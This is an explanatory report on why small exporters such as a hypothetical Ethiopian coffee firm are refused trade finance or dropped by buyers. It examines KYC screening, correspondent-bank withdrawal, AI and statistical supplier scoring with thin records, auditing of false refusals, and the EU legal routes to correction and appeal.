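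Both answers can be true. A bank that expects the checks to cost more than the client will bring in can decline the business as unprofitable, or never offer trade finance to firms of that size, before any KYC problem comes up. In the 2017 edition, banks considered about 36 percent of the transactions they rejected viable, including 15 percent rejected because the profit was too low and 21 percent because the banks needed more information or collateral. Steven Beck, who heads ADB's trade finance programme, described many institutions' attitude to smaller companies as "Why bother?", given the cost of compliance and the low returns.

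The evidence that most refusals are ordinary credit decisions is strong, particularly for Africa. Trade Treasury Payments' *A glance at bank participation and trade finance assets*, which covers the African Development Bank's 2026 report, lists weak creditworthiness (48 percent) and insufficient collateral (39 percent) as the main reasons for rejection, with money-laundering and know-your-customer rules as a further cause. GTR's *Half of SME trade finance requests rejected, WTO finds* reports that perceived company risk and missing collateral were also the top reasons in West Africa.

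Banks have some reason to worry about small firms' trade finance in Africa. Its default rates have been around 9 percent, compared with 6 to 7 percent for African trade finance overall. Worldwide, trade finance is one of the safest kinds of lending, as its advocates often say, with default rates between 0.02 and 0.62 percent on the main instruments. But an Ethiopian bank can't rely on a global average when deciding whether to lend to Dembi Ridge.

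Capital rules also discourage banks from lending to riskier borrowers. Under the international Basel standards, a bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money. The riskier the borrower looks, the larger that part is and the more the loan has to earn. In 2021, 62 percent of banks in ADB's survey named these requirements as a barrier, though they were missing from the reasons listed in 2023. A shortage of dollars can also limit trade finance, whatever the client's record. About 36 percent of African banks called it the primary constraint on their trade finance in 2020–24, twice the share in the previous period. The shortage hurts a firm that needs dollars to import a sorting machine more than one that earns them by selling coffee.

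So direct KYC refusals probably explain between a tenth and a third of the total, and the software behind them explains less, since some of those refusals would be correct and a clerk would have made others by hand. The objection leaves out how a bank decides that a firm's credit is weak. When banks named the biggest obstacles for small firms in 2023, they listed missing collateral, but also a thin record, meaning no transaction history or banking relationships and insufficient credit history. Ankita Pandey, who presented ADB's preview of the latest results, said that banks still considered too many applications unbankable "because traditional credit models struggle to assess the risk properly", and not because the businesses were weak. ADB lends and guarantees trade finance itself, so it has an interest in seeing sound borrowers that others miss, but the claim fits what Blattner and Nelson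 found in American mortgages.

In Africa, new clients, who have the least history with a bank, default less often than the portfolio as a whole. This may be because banks admit only the very best newcomers or because new loans haven't had time to go bad, so it doesn't show that banks are too hard on newcomers. The African Development Bank argues that small firms' defaults are higher but stable. If so, banks could lend to them and charge for the risk, and to some extent they do. In Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, small businesses typically pay 7 to 9 percent above the banks' refinancing rate, and large companies 4 to 5 percent. The WTO attributes these prices partly to the cost of compliance and risk management.

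### When the foreign bank leaves

A correspondent bank has a harder job than Dembi Ridge's own bank, because it knows only what the payment message contains. It has never met Yusuf and can't ask him for a document. It may face a fine if it passes on money for a person on a sanctions list, and it earns very little on payments from a small Ethiopian bank. It can look into each doubtful payment or close that bank's account. De-risking means that a bank or buyer leaves a whole country or class of clients instead of assessing each one.

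Correspondent banks have been withdrawing since the financial crisis. The World Economic Forum's *Why exporters need to mind the trade finance gap* (2020) reports that 200,000 of the more than one million correspondent relationships that existed before 2008 have disappeared, with trade finance to Africa, the Caribbean, Central and Eastern Europe and the Pacific Islands worst affected. Rules on money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions were part of the reason. Nearly 46 percent of the banks in a 2015 survey by the International Chamber of Commerce had ended correspondent relationships, according to TradeArabia's *SMEs ‘hardest hit by trade finance gaps’* (2015).

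The best evidence on what happens to exporters comes from emerging Europe. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, combined unpublished information on which local banks had lost correspondents with export data on individual firms. This let them track a firm's exports after its bank lost its connection abroad through no decision of the firm's. The version now forthcoming in a refereed journal, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports significant falls in exports among these banks' clients, especially the small and medium-sized ones. The firms sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the lost exports, so their total revenue and employment fell. Other firms closed down. The losses also showed up in national figures, with countries more exposed to the withdrawal exporting less of the affected products.

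The rise in domestic sales makes it less likely that correspondents were dropping banks whose clients were already in trouble, since a failing company would usually sell less everywhere. *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe*, an earlier policy brief by the same researchers (Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, 2021), found that exports to distant countries suffered more than exports to nearby ones. This also makes reverse causation less likely, because a weak company has no obvious reason to lose its distant customers first, whereas a bank can more easily find a replacement partner in its own region.

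The brief also includes a survey of 93 local banks, which reported growing trouble with cross-border payments and with clearing foreign currencies. Their access to the US financial system was severely restricted. Russian and Austrian banks had imperfectly replaced some of the lost partners, but sanctions since 2022 have probably closed much of the Russian route. If distance makes the damage worse, an Ethiopian exporter to Germany could lose more than a Serbian one. This is an extrapolation, but Africa is unlikely to be better off.

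A clean record, audited accounts and a passport with the right spelling would not have helped the firms in these studies, because the decision concerned their bank. The legal penalties and small fees would be enough to make another bank stop serving theirs, even without screening software. The software may contribute indirectly, since every false match on an Ethiopian name adds to the cost of serving an Ethiopian bank, but no one seems to have measured how much that cost affects decisions to withdraw.

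African banks have filled some of the gap left by the banks that withdrew. Six of the seven banks that most often confirm letters of credit in Africa are now African, while earlier surveys had only two African banks in the top ten. These banks probably know local firms and lenders better than a bank in New York does, but they still depend on their own correspondent banks for dollars.

### What AI has changed

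In ADB's latest survey, 84 percent of banks already use AI for fraud prevention and risk analysis, and 57 percent are exploring whether it could help them lend more, according to Eco-Business. The fraud and risk category could include a language model that compares a bill of lading with a letter of credit, or a statistical fraud score that the bank has run for 15 years. The largest banks aim to remove manual steps and speed up transactions, according to Euromoney's *Trade Finance Survey 2025 rankings report* (2025).

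African banks are far behind in adopting digital tools for trade finance. Only 28 percent of those in the African Development Bank's survey had adopted any digital tools or platforms for it, and the surveyed banks blamed high costs and inadequate infrastructure. Dembi Ridge's own bank is therefore likely to handle the loan on paper, and any AI in the deal probably belongs to the German bank or the correspondent bank.

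Nobody has yet shown that AI raises or lowers small firms' approval rates in trade finance. The near-parity in the latest survey followed a period of rapid adoption, and ADB thinks better screening and support for small clients may have helped, along with lending by financial technology firms. But it also suggests that the change may reflect discouraged firms no longer applying. The Star's *Global trade finance gap at US$2.5 trillion as global trade tensions rise* (2026) reports that Beck told Reuters the effect of the technology platforms needs deeper study. Comparing the banks in the survey would not isolate AI's effect, because if 84 percent of 110 providers use it, only about 18 don't, and those are probably smaller banks in poorer countries with different clients.

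AI could most plausibly help by making checks cheaper. Suppose a bank earns 4 percent a year above its own borrowing costs on a 90-day loan, or about 1 percent of the amount. If the checks cost $800, the bank needs to lend at least $80,000 to cover them, before any losses. If having software read the documents and an employee review only the doubtful points cuts the cost to $150, a loan of $15,000 is enough. Bankers seem to expect more from cheaper checks than from better judgement. In the 2023 edition of ADB's survey, just under half thought digital tools would reduce refusals of small firms, while more expected faster compliance.

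But banks could use the savings to process more business from existing clients instead of serving small firms. Fraud models could also make things worse for small exporters if banks trained them mostly on large companies' documents, because a handwritten packing list from a coffee warehouse would look unusual. Nobody has measured either effect, and banks' refusal rates would not show whether the refusals were mistaken.

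A bank could run a modest experiment to find out whether small firms that its software marks as doubtful would ship their goods and repay. It would pick some of their applications at random and give them to a loan officer who hasn't seen the mark, then lend to the firms the officer approved. After a season, it could compare their default rate with the 9 percent rate on small firms' trade finance in Africa. At $15,000 each, 100 such loans would put $1.5 million at risk, and a development bank could guarantee most of it.

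## Judging suppliers who have few records

A loan officer who rechecks applications the software marked as doubtful may find sound firms among them. Buyers and scoring companies can also find such firms by admitting when they don't know enough, asking for one more record, looking for records in new places, sharing the cost of collecting them, or testing suppliers with small orders. The most useful measurements come from lending and cybersecurity, where someone eventually finds out which firms defaulted or suffered a breach.

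### Returning "not enough data"

A score of 55 looks the same on a clerk's screen whether it rests on one record or on 16. The earlier example had a group average of 50, τ = 10, σ = 20 and a pass mark of 60. In that example, a firm that scores 55 has a 29 percent chance of a true quality above 60 if it has one record, and a 13 percent chance if it has 16.

Software can report this chance next to the score and abstain when it is neither high nor low. Suppose the software accepts a firm only if the chance that its true quality is above 60 is at least 95 percent, and refuses it only if that chance is at most 5 percent. It marks all other firms "not enough data" and sends them to a person. Among firms with one record each, the software would refuse about 15 percent and send the other 85 percent to a person. Without abstention, it would refuse nearly 99 percent.

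Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, traces it to Chow's work on errors and rejections in pattern recognition. It also warns that a stricter procedure can seem to make fewer mistakes simply because it defers more cases, including ones it would have got right. A scoring company that advertises a low error rate should therefore also publish the share of suppliers it decided on.

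Abstention also makes the firms with the fewest records wait the longest, because they are sent to a person more often. With 16 records per firm, the same rule would send only 36 percent of firms to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a two-track process in which some people get an AI-assisted decision and others get an unaided human one. Because uncertain predictions are most common in under-represented groups, abstention can widen the gaps between groups.

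Whether the second track is worse depends on how reviewers handle the files. If 1,000 one-record firms apply, about 850 files go to a compliance team that may have ten people. A reviewer who sees "Ethiopia", "coffee" and three blanks in Dembi Ridge's file may well refuse the firm on the same assumptions the software would have used. The buyer can check this by counting refusals. If reviewers refuse 95 percent of the files the software passes to them, abstention has mostly delayed refusals.

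Reviewers would probably do better with a list of the missing facts and the exporter's phone number than with a total score that fills in the gaps. Under the amended EU due diligence directive, a result of "not enough data" would also be good evidence that the buyer is allowed to question a smaller partner directly.

### Which record to ask for next

Once a person has the file, the obvious step is to ask for another record. The table shows how more records change the result for the firm with a true quality of 75, using the same formula as before.

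| Independent records | Weight on the firm's own records | Expected score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55.0 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 58.3 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 60.7 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 92% |

The firm needs three records for its expected score to pass. That is encouraging, since two extra documents are a modest request, but the firm would still fail 44 percent of the time because its records might happen to understate its quality. It needs eight records to be fairly sure of passing.

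The records also have to be independent. If the same bookkeeper fills in three questionnaires and misunderstands the term "recruitment fee" each time, all three contain the same mistake. If half of the error variance were common to all the firm's records, three of them would raise its expected score only to 56.8, and no number of them would raise it above 58.3. A buyer that already has a questionnaire learns more from a delivery history or an outsider's visit than from a second questionnaire.

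A site visit with a typical error of 5 points counts as much as 16 ordinary records with a typical error of 20 points, because a record's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its error. A video visit with a typical error of about 14 points would count as two ordinary records. Dembi Ridge already has one record, so a video visit would give it the equivalent of three.

A buyer should spend its money on further checks where the result could change the decision. Of the firms that score 55 on one record, about 9 percent would pass after a second ordinary record and 26 percent after a site visit. Of those that score 45, almost none would pass after a second record and about 3 percent after a visit. S&P Global's funnel sends questionnaires to the suppliers with the highest modelled risk, which makes sense for finding abuse among existing suppliers. A buyer looking for sound firms among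 refused applicants would start with those just below the limit.

### Records from new places

Dembi Ridge produces more evidence than its file contains. The difficulty is that each kind of evidence answers only some of the buyer's questions.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and cash flow | Whether the firm has money and pays on time | Shows nothing about working conditions, and cash payments leave no trace |
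| Export records | Whether the firm ships regularly and keeps its customers | Doesn't help a first-time exporter |
| Worker surveys | Wages, hours, threats, recruitment fees | Workers in a small firm are easy to identify |
| Site visit by video | Whether the warehouse exists, who works there, what the equipment looks like | The owner holds the camera |

Lenders have tested the first row most thoroughly. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), lenders in sub-Saharan Africa turned to such data partly because credit bureaus cover few people there, and partly because mobile money leaves a trail of transactions that has no equivalent in rich countries. The paper cites Björkegren and Grissen (2020), who found that mobile phone call records predicted whether people in a Latin American sample would repay small loans. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which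 uses bank statements to score small firms in Malaysia, cites a study of two Indian financial technology firms. Transaction data from their platforms predicted creditworthiness as well as credit bureau data did, and using both kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

This is good news for firms that no credit bureau covers, although the repayment data again include only people who got a loan. Alternative data have not made digital lending safe, either. According to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnographic study of credit scoring in Nairobi, defaults on digital loans in Kenya have reached 40 percent, and lenders have responded with more scoring and more data. These defaults don't prove that the data are useless, because they may result as much from fast lending to people in difficulty as from poor predictions.

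If Dembi Ridge paid its 300 farmers by mobile money instead of cash, it would have a dated record of every purchase within one season. The record would help its bank judge the harvest loan and help the roaster confirm that farmers get paid. It would also show the bank, and perhaps a scoring company, what 300 families earn. The farmers would lose privacy, although the exporter would get the loan.

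Lenders may not need so much data. *Risk, Data, Alignment* also cites a study by Shema at a large Rwandan phone company, where records of airtime top-ups alone predicted about as well as much more intrusive customer data. A buyer could similarly ask for the number and dates of payments, without names or amounts.

Firms may also start to manipulate whatever the score measures. An exporter who learns that a bank looks for steady cash flow can move the same money between two accounts every week. An exporter who expects a video call can send the youngest workers home. Evidence is harder to fake when it comes from a body with no stake in the order, such as a customs office, or when the buyer chooses the time of a video call and tells the owner where to point the camera.

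Mixing new data into a score can also make refusals harder to understand. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* combines a simple, readable model with a second model that corrects it, and calculates how much the second model affected the decision on each applicant. A loan officer could then see that Dembi Ridge was refused mostly because of its phone records and ask Yusuf about them.

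### Better models and the Azerbaijani loans

A bank could also keep the data it has and use a better model. Karimova (2024) tried this in *Application of AI in Credit Risk Scoring for Small Business Loans*, using five years of data from a bank in Azerbaijan. The bank's existing method was a logistic regression, which estimates a firm's chance of default from a weighted sum of facts about it. Karimova compared it with a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their answers. Both models used the same facts, including revenue growth, swings in cash flow, debt, profit margin, and how closely revenue followed the prices of oil, cotton and grain.

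| Measure | Existing method | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 69% | 83% |
| Firms flagged as likely to default that did default | 65% | 81% |
| Defaulting firms that the model flagged | 56% | 77% |

The second row, which matters most to a sound firm, gives the share of flagged firms that would have repaid. That share fell from 35 to 19 percent with the random forest. A bank that refused every flagged firm would turn away far fewer sound ones if it used the random forest.

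This result is weak evidence. Every firm in the data already had a loan, so the bank had already judged each one creditworthy. Karimova doesn't state how many firms there were, and the code printed with the study could not produce results like these, because it invents 1,000 firms and assigns defaults to them at random. Karimova also could not independently check the figures that the firms had given the bank.

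Karimova argues that such models would treat small firms more fairly, because banks charge them more or turn them away when they lack a long financial history. But the study compared two models on firms that had financial data, so it can't show how a random forest would treat a firm with almost none. Blattner and Nelson found that better models hardly narrowed the gap between groups in American mortgage data. The Azerbaijani figures are more relevant to firms that have accounts but that a crude formula misjudges.

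### Scoring a firm from its website

Buyers also worry about hackers who get into their systems through a supplier. To estimate that risk, scoring companies scan the internet for a firm's computers and check them for weaknesses. This method fails for many small firms, because they rent space from cloud providers such as Amazon and have no network addresses of their own.

Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, used the firm's website instead. Their program visits the home page and up to about 20 other pages and notes the technologies the site uses, such as a particular shopping cart, an old version of a programming library or a service that blocks bots. This produced 1,013 facts per site. They trained a model on 1,748 website records of organisations attacked in 2022 or 2023 and on 3,971 popular websites with no known attack.

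The model's accuracy was 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It remained accurate on ransomware victims from 2024 that were not in its training data. The program could read over 95 percent of the victims' websites, so the method could extend scores to a very large number of firms that scans miss.

An accuracy of 0.89 still leads to many false alerts, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 20 of a buyer's 1,000 suppliers will suffer one. If the limit is set so that the model wrongly flags 10 percent of safe firms, it would catch between 12 and 16 of the 20 but also flag 98 safe firms. About six in seven flagged firms would be safe, so a flag is a useful reason to telephone a supplier but a poor reason to drop one.

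In the same study, a model given only each organisation's sector scored 0.91 on one set of attacks and 0.81 on the other. Adding the website data raised the scores to 0.95 and 0.90, so each organisation's own records helped, but much of the accuracy came from sector averages.

It is unclear how well the method works for very small firms. The attack reports are skewed towards larger organisations, and Sarabi and colleagues acknowledge that the model might partly be distinguishing large companies from small ones. To filter out personal blogs, they dropped websites without a privacy policy from the safe group, which removed nearly half of the sites their program could read. A small exporter's one-page site could easily have been among those. They don't report separate results for small firms. One of the researchers works for a company that analyses risk. The method still couldn't score Dembi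 Ridge, which has no website.

### Language models that assess suppliers

Much of the evidence small firms can offer is text, photographs and forms in several languages, which language models can read cheaply. If a model can read a photographed payroll book in Amharic, Dembi Ridge may not need to produce a new record.

*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multicriteria Decision-Making for Supplier Selection* (2026) assessed 362 Vietnamese textile and clothing firms by combining weighted scores with written assessments from DistilGPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that is far weaker than current ones. The study had 64 facts about each firm, so it can't show how such software would treat a firm with few records, like Dembi Ridge.

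Researchers at Constructor University in Germany propose dividing the work of choosing suppliers between a language model, explicit rules and people. idw's *Accountable AI* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, describes their framework, published in October 2026. The language model interprets the buyer's request, organises and analyses the evidence that suppliers provide, and explains the results in plain language. The analysis that decides between suppliers follows explicit rules. People step in at key stages and remain responsible for the assumptions, the evidence and the outcome.

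This division would make a refusal easier to trace, because a reviewer could see which rule caused it, but it would not by itself help a firm with few records. If a rule gives a missing certificate zero points, the language model will explain the zero clearly and a person may approve it. Researchers could test the framework for this problem by removing documents at random from some suppliers' files and counting how often the reviewers noticed that the firm was the same.

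Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* summarises a study in the *Journal of Business Logistics*, in which language models were good at judging whether a supplier met minimum requirements but less reliable at deciding which supplier was better. This suggests using them to check suppliers against a short list of requirements rather than to rank them. For Dembi Ridge, such a check would also be fairer, since a ranking rewards whoever has submitted the most material.

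### Sharing the cost of one check

In the earlier example, a $4,000 site visit was worth paying for only if the order exceeded about $50,000. If five buyers shared the visit report, each would pay $800, and the smallest order worth a visit would fall to about $10,000. For a $2,000 trial order to justify a visit, 26 buyers would have to share the report. Sharing would also remove some of the duplicate forms that Dembi Ridge's bookkeeper has to fill in.

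Before buyers can share a report, they have to agree on which firm it describes. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, identifies firms across borders, though most small firms don't have one. Open Supply Hub, a free public register that began with clothing factories, gives each production site its own number and lists the companies that have reported a connection with it. These identifiers would keep a story about another firm's unpaid wages out of Dembi Ridge's file and bring together its own scattered records, but they contain no information about how Dembi Ridge treats its workers.

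Farmers can share an inspection in a similar way through group certification. The group checks all its members, and an outside auditor examines the group's records and visits a sample of farms. A common rule of thumb is to visit the square root of the number of members, which would be about 18 of Dembi Ridge's 300 farms. Sampling makes a certificate affordable but can miss problems. If 15 of the 300 farms broke the rules, a random sample of 18 would include at least one of them only about 60 percent of the time, so the certificate's reliability also depends on how honestly the group inspects its own members.

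Shared checks can also create new costs for the firms they are meant to help. An LEI carries an annual fee, and an assessment company may charge the supplier for its report. A $600 report fee would equal 0.5 percent of the value of one container of coffee but 30 percent of a $2,000 trial order. If three customers each required a different platform, Dembi Ridge would pay three times. Buyers gain the most from a shared report and could split the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Pallais found the same problem with first jobs.

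A mistake in a shared report also does more damage. If an auditor misjudges Dembi Ridge in a private report for one buyer, the firm loses one customer, but if the report is shared, it could lose all five. The more buyers reuse an assessment, the more the firm needs a way to correct it.

### Small orders with limits that rise

A trial order creates a record of whether the coffee arrives on time and tastes like the sample, which the buyer can't learn from documents. Microlenders have long worked this way, starting borrowers on small loans and raising the limit as they repay.

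A few clean deliveries can justify an order when the worst outcome is losing the shipment. On the earlier figures, the roaster earns $10,000 on a $120,000 container, so it should accept at most a one in 13 chance of trouble. Suppose it first estimates Dembi Ridge's chance of failing to deliver at one in 10 and counts each clean delivery as one more success, so that the estimate falls to one in 11, then one in 12, and so on. After four clean deliveries the estimate is one in 14, and the container is worth ordering.

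If the four trial orders were worth $5,000 each and the roaster stopped at the first failure, it would expect to lose about $220 on them in total. The chance that all four go well is 69 percent, and the first container would then bring an expected profit of about $710. Allowing for the chance that the trials fail, that profit is worth about $490 at the outset, more than double the expected loss on the trials. These figures leave out the paperwork for four shipments, which could easily cost more than $490 if the roaster does as much for each one as for a container. Coffee also has one main harvest a year, so the roaster would have to ship all four lots in the same season or wait years for the result.

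Trial orders are a poor way to check for forced labour. A scandal over ten sacks would harm the roaster about as much as one over a container, and a clean delivery shows little about how the exporter treated the workers who packed it. The roaster therefore needs a visit or a worker survey to assess that risk, but can use the trial order to judge reliability.

A dishonest firm can also behave well until orders are large enough to be worth cheating on, so the limit on order size should rise in steps. Each step should be small enough that the supplier would lose more future business by cheating than it could gain from one order.

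### Auditing the refusals

A scoring company or buyer that adopts any of these methods should check whether sound firms with few records still have a higher false-refusal rate than other sound firms. This rate is the number of sound firms refused divided by the number of sound firms screened. To estimate it, an auditor has to visit random samples of both refused and accepted firms.

The auditor should compare firms with short and long records within the same country and size class. For example, the auditor could pair equally sound Ethiopian coffee exporters with about 20 employees each. If the screening system refuses the firm with the shorter record more often across many such pairs, the short record is the likely reason.

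These rates are unreliable for small groups. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measures used to judge software vary widely when there are few cases, because only a few values are possible. If an auditor finds four sound exporters in a country, the false-refusal rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Suppose the tool actually refuses 20 percent of sound firms there. The audit would show a rate of zero 41 percent of the time and a rate of 50 percent or more 18 percent of the time. A vendor could therefore truthfully publish a rate of zero while a critic truthfully published 50 percent for the same tool.

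If none of the firms visited in a country turned out to be sound, the false refusal rate is undefined because the formula divides by zero. An auditor who records it as 0 percent gives the tool a perfect result for a country where nobody learned anything about false refusals.

Briscoe and colleagues propose testing how surprising a group's result would be if the tool treated that group like a larger reference group. Suppose the tool refuses 10 percent of sound firms elsewhere, but in Ethiopia it refused three of eight, or 37.5 percent. If the true rate in Ethiopia were also 10 percent, the tool would do at least this badly about 4 percent of the time, which is a reason to look closer. But an auditor who checked 40 countries with this few firms would expect one or two such results by luck alone, so picking out the worst country afterwards proves little.

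Briscoe and colleagues also propose smoothing the small group's figures by adding a few imaginary cases in the same proportions as the reference group. Suppose the auditor visited ten Ethiopian firms, the eight sound ones (three of them refused) and two unsafe ones, and that 8 percent of firms elsewhere were sound and refused and 72 percent were sound and accepted. Adding ten imaginary cases gives 3.8 refusals among 16 sound firms, and the false-refusal rate falls from 37.5 to about 24 percent. In tests on American criminal justice and income data, with groups of 5 to 150 people, smoothing brought all 15 measures closer to their values for the full group. It helped least with the false positive rate, which is another name for the false-refusal rate. Briscoe and colleagues recommend a reference group of at least 100.

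Smoothing uses the same kind of arithmetic that kept Dembi Ridge below the pass mark. It pulls a small group's rate towards everyone else's average, which makes the estimate steadier but hides part of the problem if the tool does treat Ethiopian firms worse. An auditor looking for that harm should publish the raw counts next to the smoothed rate.

More visits are the only full solution. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false-refusal rates of 10 and 20 percent, an auditor needs about 200 sound firms in each group. At $4,000 a visit, visiting both groups would cost at least $1.6 million, which no single coffee buyer is likely to spend. Several buyers that rent the same platform could share the cost, or the company that sells the platform could pay it. An auditor would also reach 200 much sooner by grouping firms by length of record across many countries than by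 counting each country separately.

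## Notice, correction and appeal

An audit can show that a screening tool refuses too many sound firms, but it doesn't restore their lost orders. To recover its order, Dembi Ridge would have to find out that a score had counted against it, see the data behind the score, and persuade someone with the power to change it. Few existing routes offer all of this, and the firm's rights depend on its legal form. If Dembi Ridge is a registered company, it has some rights over ratings of its social and environmental record. If it is Yusuf trading in his own name, he lacks those rights but has much broader ones over his personal data.

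### Personal data and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. The person can then give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

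The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a company makes an automated decision when it produces a score that its client draws strongly on, even if the client makes the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA had kept its factors and weights secret. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would not have known enough to explain it.

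In February 2025 the court ruled on a similar case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that such a customer must get an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that giving the formula is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. On the hypothetical platform, a sole trader with Dembi Ridge's file could learn that audited accounts like its neighbour's would have cut its score from 63 to 59, just below the alert limit.

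The GDPR covers personal data that an organisation processes through an EU office, wherever the person lives, so an Ethiopian sole trader has the same rights against a German roaster as a German trader does. If an American scoring company without an EU office produced the score, the trader would have to pursue the roaster instead. It is less clear whether losing an order counts as a "similarly significant" effect. That seems plausible for someone who lives off a few export orders, but no EU court seems to have ruled on a supplier score. A roaster could also avoid Article 22 by having an employee properly consider each file, but that review would itself help the trader.

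An organisation has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the case is complex. A complaint to a data protection authority is free but can be slow. In the SCHUFA case, the authority in Hesse rejected the complaint in 2020, and the EU court ruled more than three years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that companies could more easily justify automated decisions about contracts.

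If Dembi Ridge is a company, the GDPR does not cover its accounts, certificates or risk score. The regulation still covers Yusuf's name, birth date and shareholding, so he could make a German bank correct a wrong birth date in its records.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Euronews (2025) gives the assessment of loan applications as an example of a high-risk use, but the Act's list of high-risk uses covers creditworthiness only for individuals, and it doesn't include supplier scoring.

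*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not change the dates of other duties. The right to an explanation is in a chapter that was not postponed, so it formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice it probably has little effect before December 2027. Even then, the Act will not apply to systems already on the market unless their makers change the design significantly, so a bank could keep using an old credit model for years.

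A sole trader abroad has a further problem, because the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU. By contrast, it applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 85, *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, lets any person or company report a suspected breach. Dembi Ridge could therefore complain, but as long as supplier scoring is off the list, it would struggle to find a rule that the scoring company had broken.

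### Corrections to ESG ratings

A more promising law for companies is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. It has applied since 2 July 2026, according to One Stop ESG's *The EU ESG Rating Regulation Is Now Live* (2026). Lawmakers wrote it mainly for investors, but they acknowledged in the preamble that buyers also use ESG ratings for supply chains. Its definition of a rating includes scores that software calculates without an analyst, and scores of a firm's exposure to risk. A grade based only on country and industry, like the one S&P Global sells, seems to fit that definition.

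The regulation protects a rated company even if it never asked for a rating, and no rule limits this to companies in the EU. A rating company must do the following:

- Notify the firm at least two full working days before it first issues a rating, so that the firm can point out factual errors.
- Give the firm, on request and free of charge, the data it has collected, "estimated or computed" about the firm.
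- Investigate complaints fairly, using staff who did not work on the rating, and report the outcome within a reasonable time.

The second duty matters most for a firm with little data on record, because it should reveal which values the rating company has filled in. Rules specifying what rating companies must disclose to the firms they rate are also in force, according to Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers*.

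A filled-in value isn't necessarily a factual error, though. If a rating company gives Dembi Ridge 70 for policies because the average in Ethiopia is 70, the number is a correct average, and under the preamble rated firms must not influence the method or the result. Dembi Ridge would do better to complain that the rating isn't representative of the firm, which the regulation lists as a separate ground. The rating company would have to investigate, but it wouldn't have to change the rating, and could do so only in line with its published method. A company whose method is to use national averages could therefore reject the complaint and still comply with the regulation.

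Two days is also very short notice. A firm whose bookkeeper receives the email on Monday could be rated on Thursday, and a firm without a website may not get the email at all. The duty to notify applies only before the first rating, so a firm already rated in 2024 cannot count on a message.

The regulation doesn't cover a score that a buyer commissions only for itself, a feed of raw data such as news alerts, or a product that merely incorporates part of a rating. Small rating companies based in the EU can spend their first three years under lighter rules, which include neither the advance notice nor the complaints procedure. The regulation also excludes sole traders, because a rated firm has to be a legal person. The procedures are only a few months old, so there is no record yet of how often a complaint changes a rating.

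### Rating companies' own reviews

Rating companies already accept some corrections voluntarily, and uploading information to Prewave or completing S&P Global's questionnaire may be faster than making a formal complaint. But these options help only suppliers that know about their score, and rating companies rarely publish how often a review changes a score.

A regulator can push companies to carry out such reviews. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses. The commission had accused it of charging small firms for a product that was supposed to improve their scores while giving them no reliable way to fix errors. Under the order, the company must either delete information that a business disputes or investigate it free of charge.

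Without such an order, a firm may have to sue. The Finsbury Park Mosque in London lost its account at HSBC in 2014. It later discovered that World-Check, a database banks use to screen clients, had listed it under terrorism because of information from before 2005, when the mosque had different managers. In 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database, apologised and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. The mosque had British lawyers and a claim in a British court. Few coffee exporters could do the same, and even the mosque waited more than two years after losing its account for a correction.

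### Complaints from a supplier that a buyer has dropped

From July 2029 the largest companies in the EU must run a complaints procedure under the due diligence directive. The amended text (European Union, 2026) allows people and organisations to complain if an "adverse impact" affects or might affect them. Trade unions may also complain, as may experienced campaign groups on environmental matters. An adverse impact is a human rights abuse or environmental harm of a kind the directive lists, so a lost order does not count. Dembi Ridge's workers could therefore use the roaster's procedure to complain about Dembi Ridge, but Dembi Ridge could not use it to contest its own suspension.

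The European Union's 2026 amending directive weakened Dembi Ridge's position further. It removed companies' duty to consult stakeholders before suspending a supplier, and it dropped "entities" whose interests were at stake from the definition of stakeholders. The definition now covers workers, their representatives, and affected individuals and communities, so it includes Dembi Ridge's 18 employees but not the firm itself.

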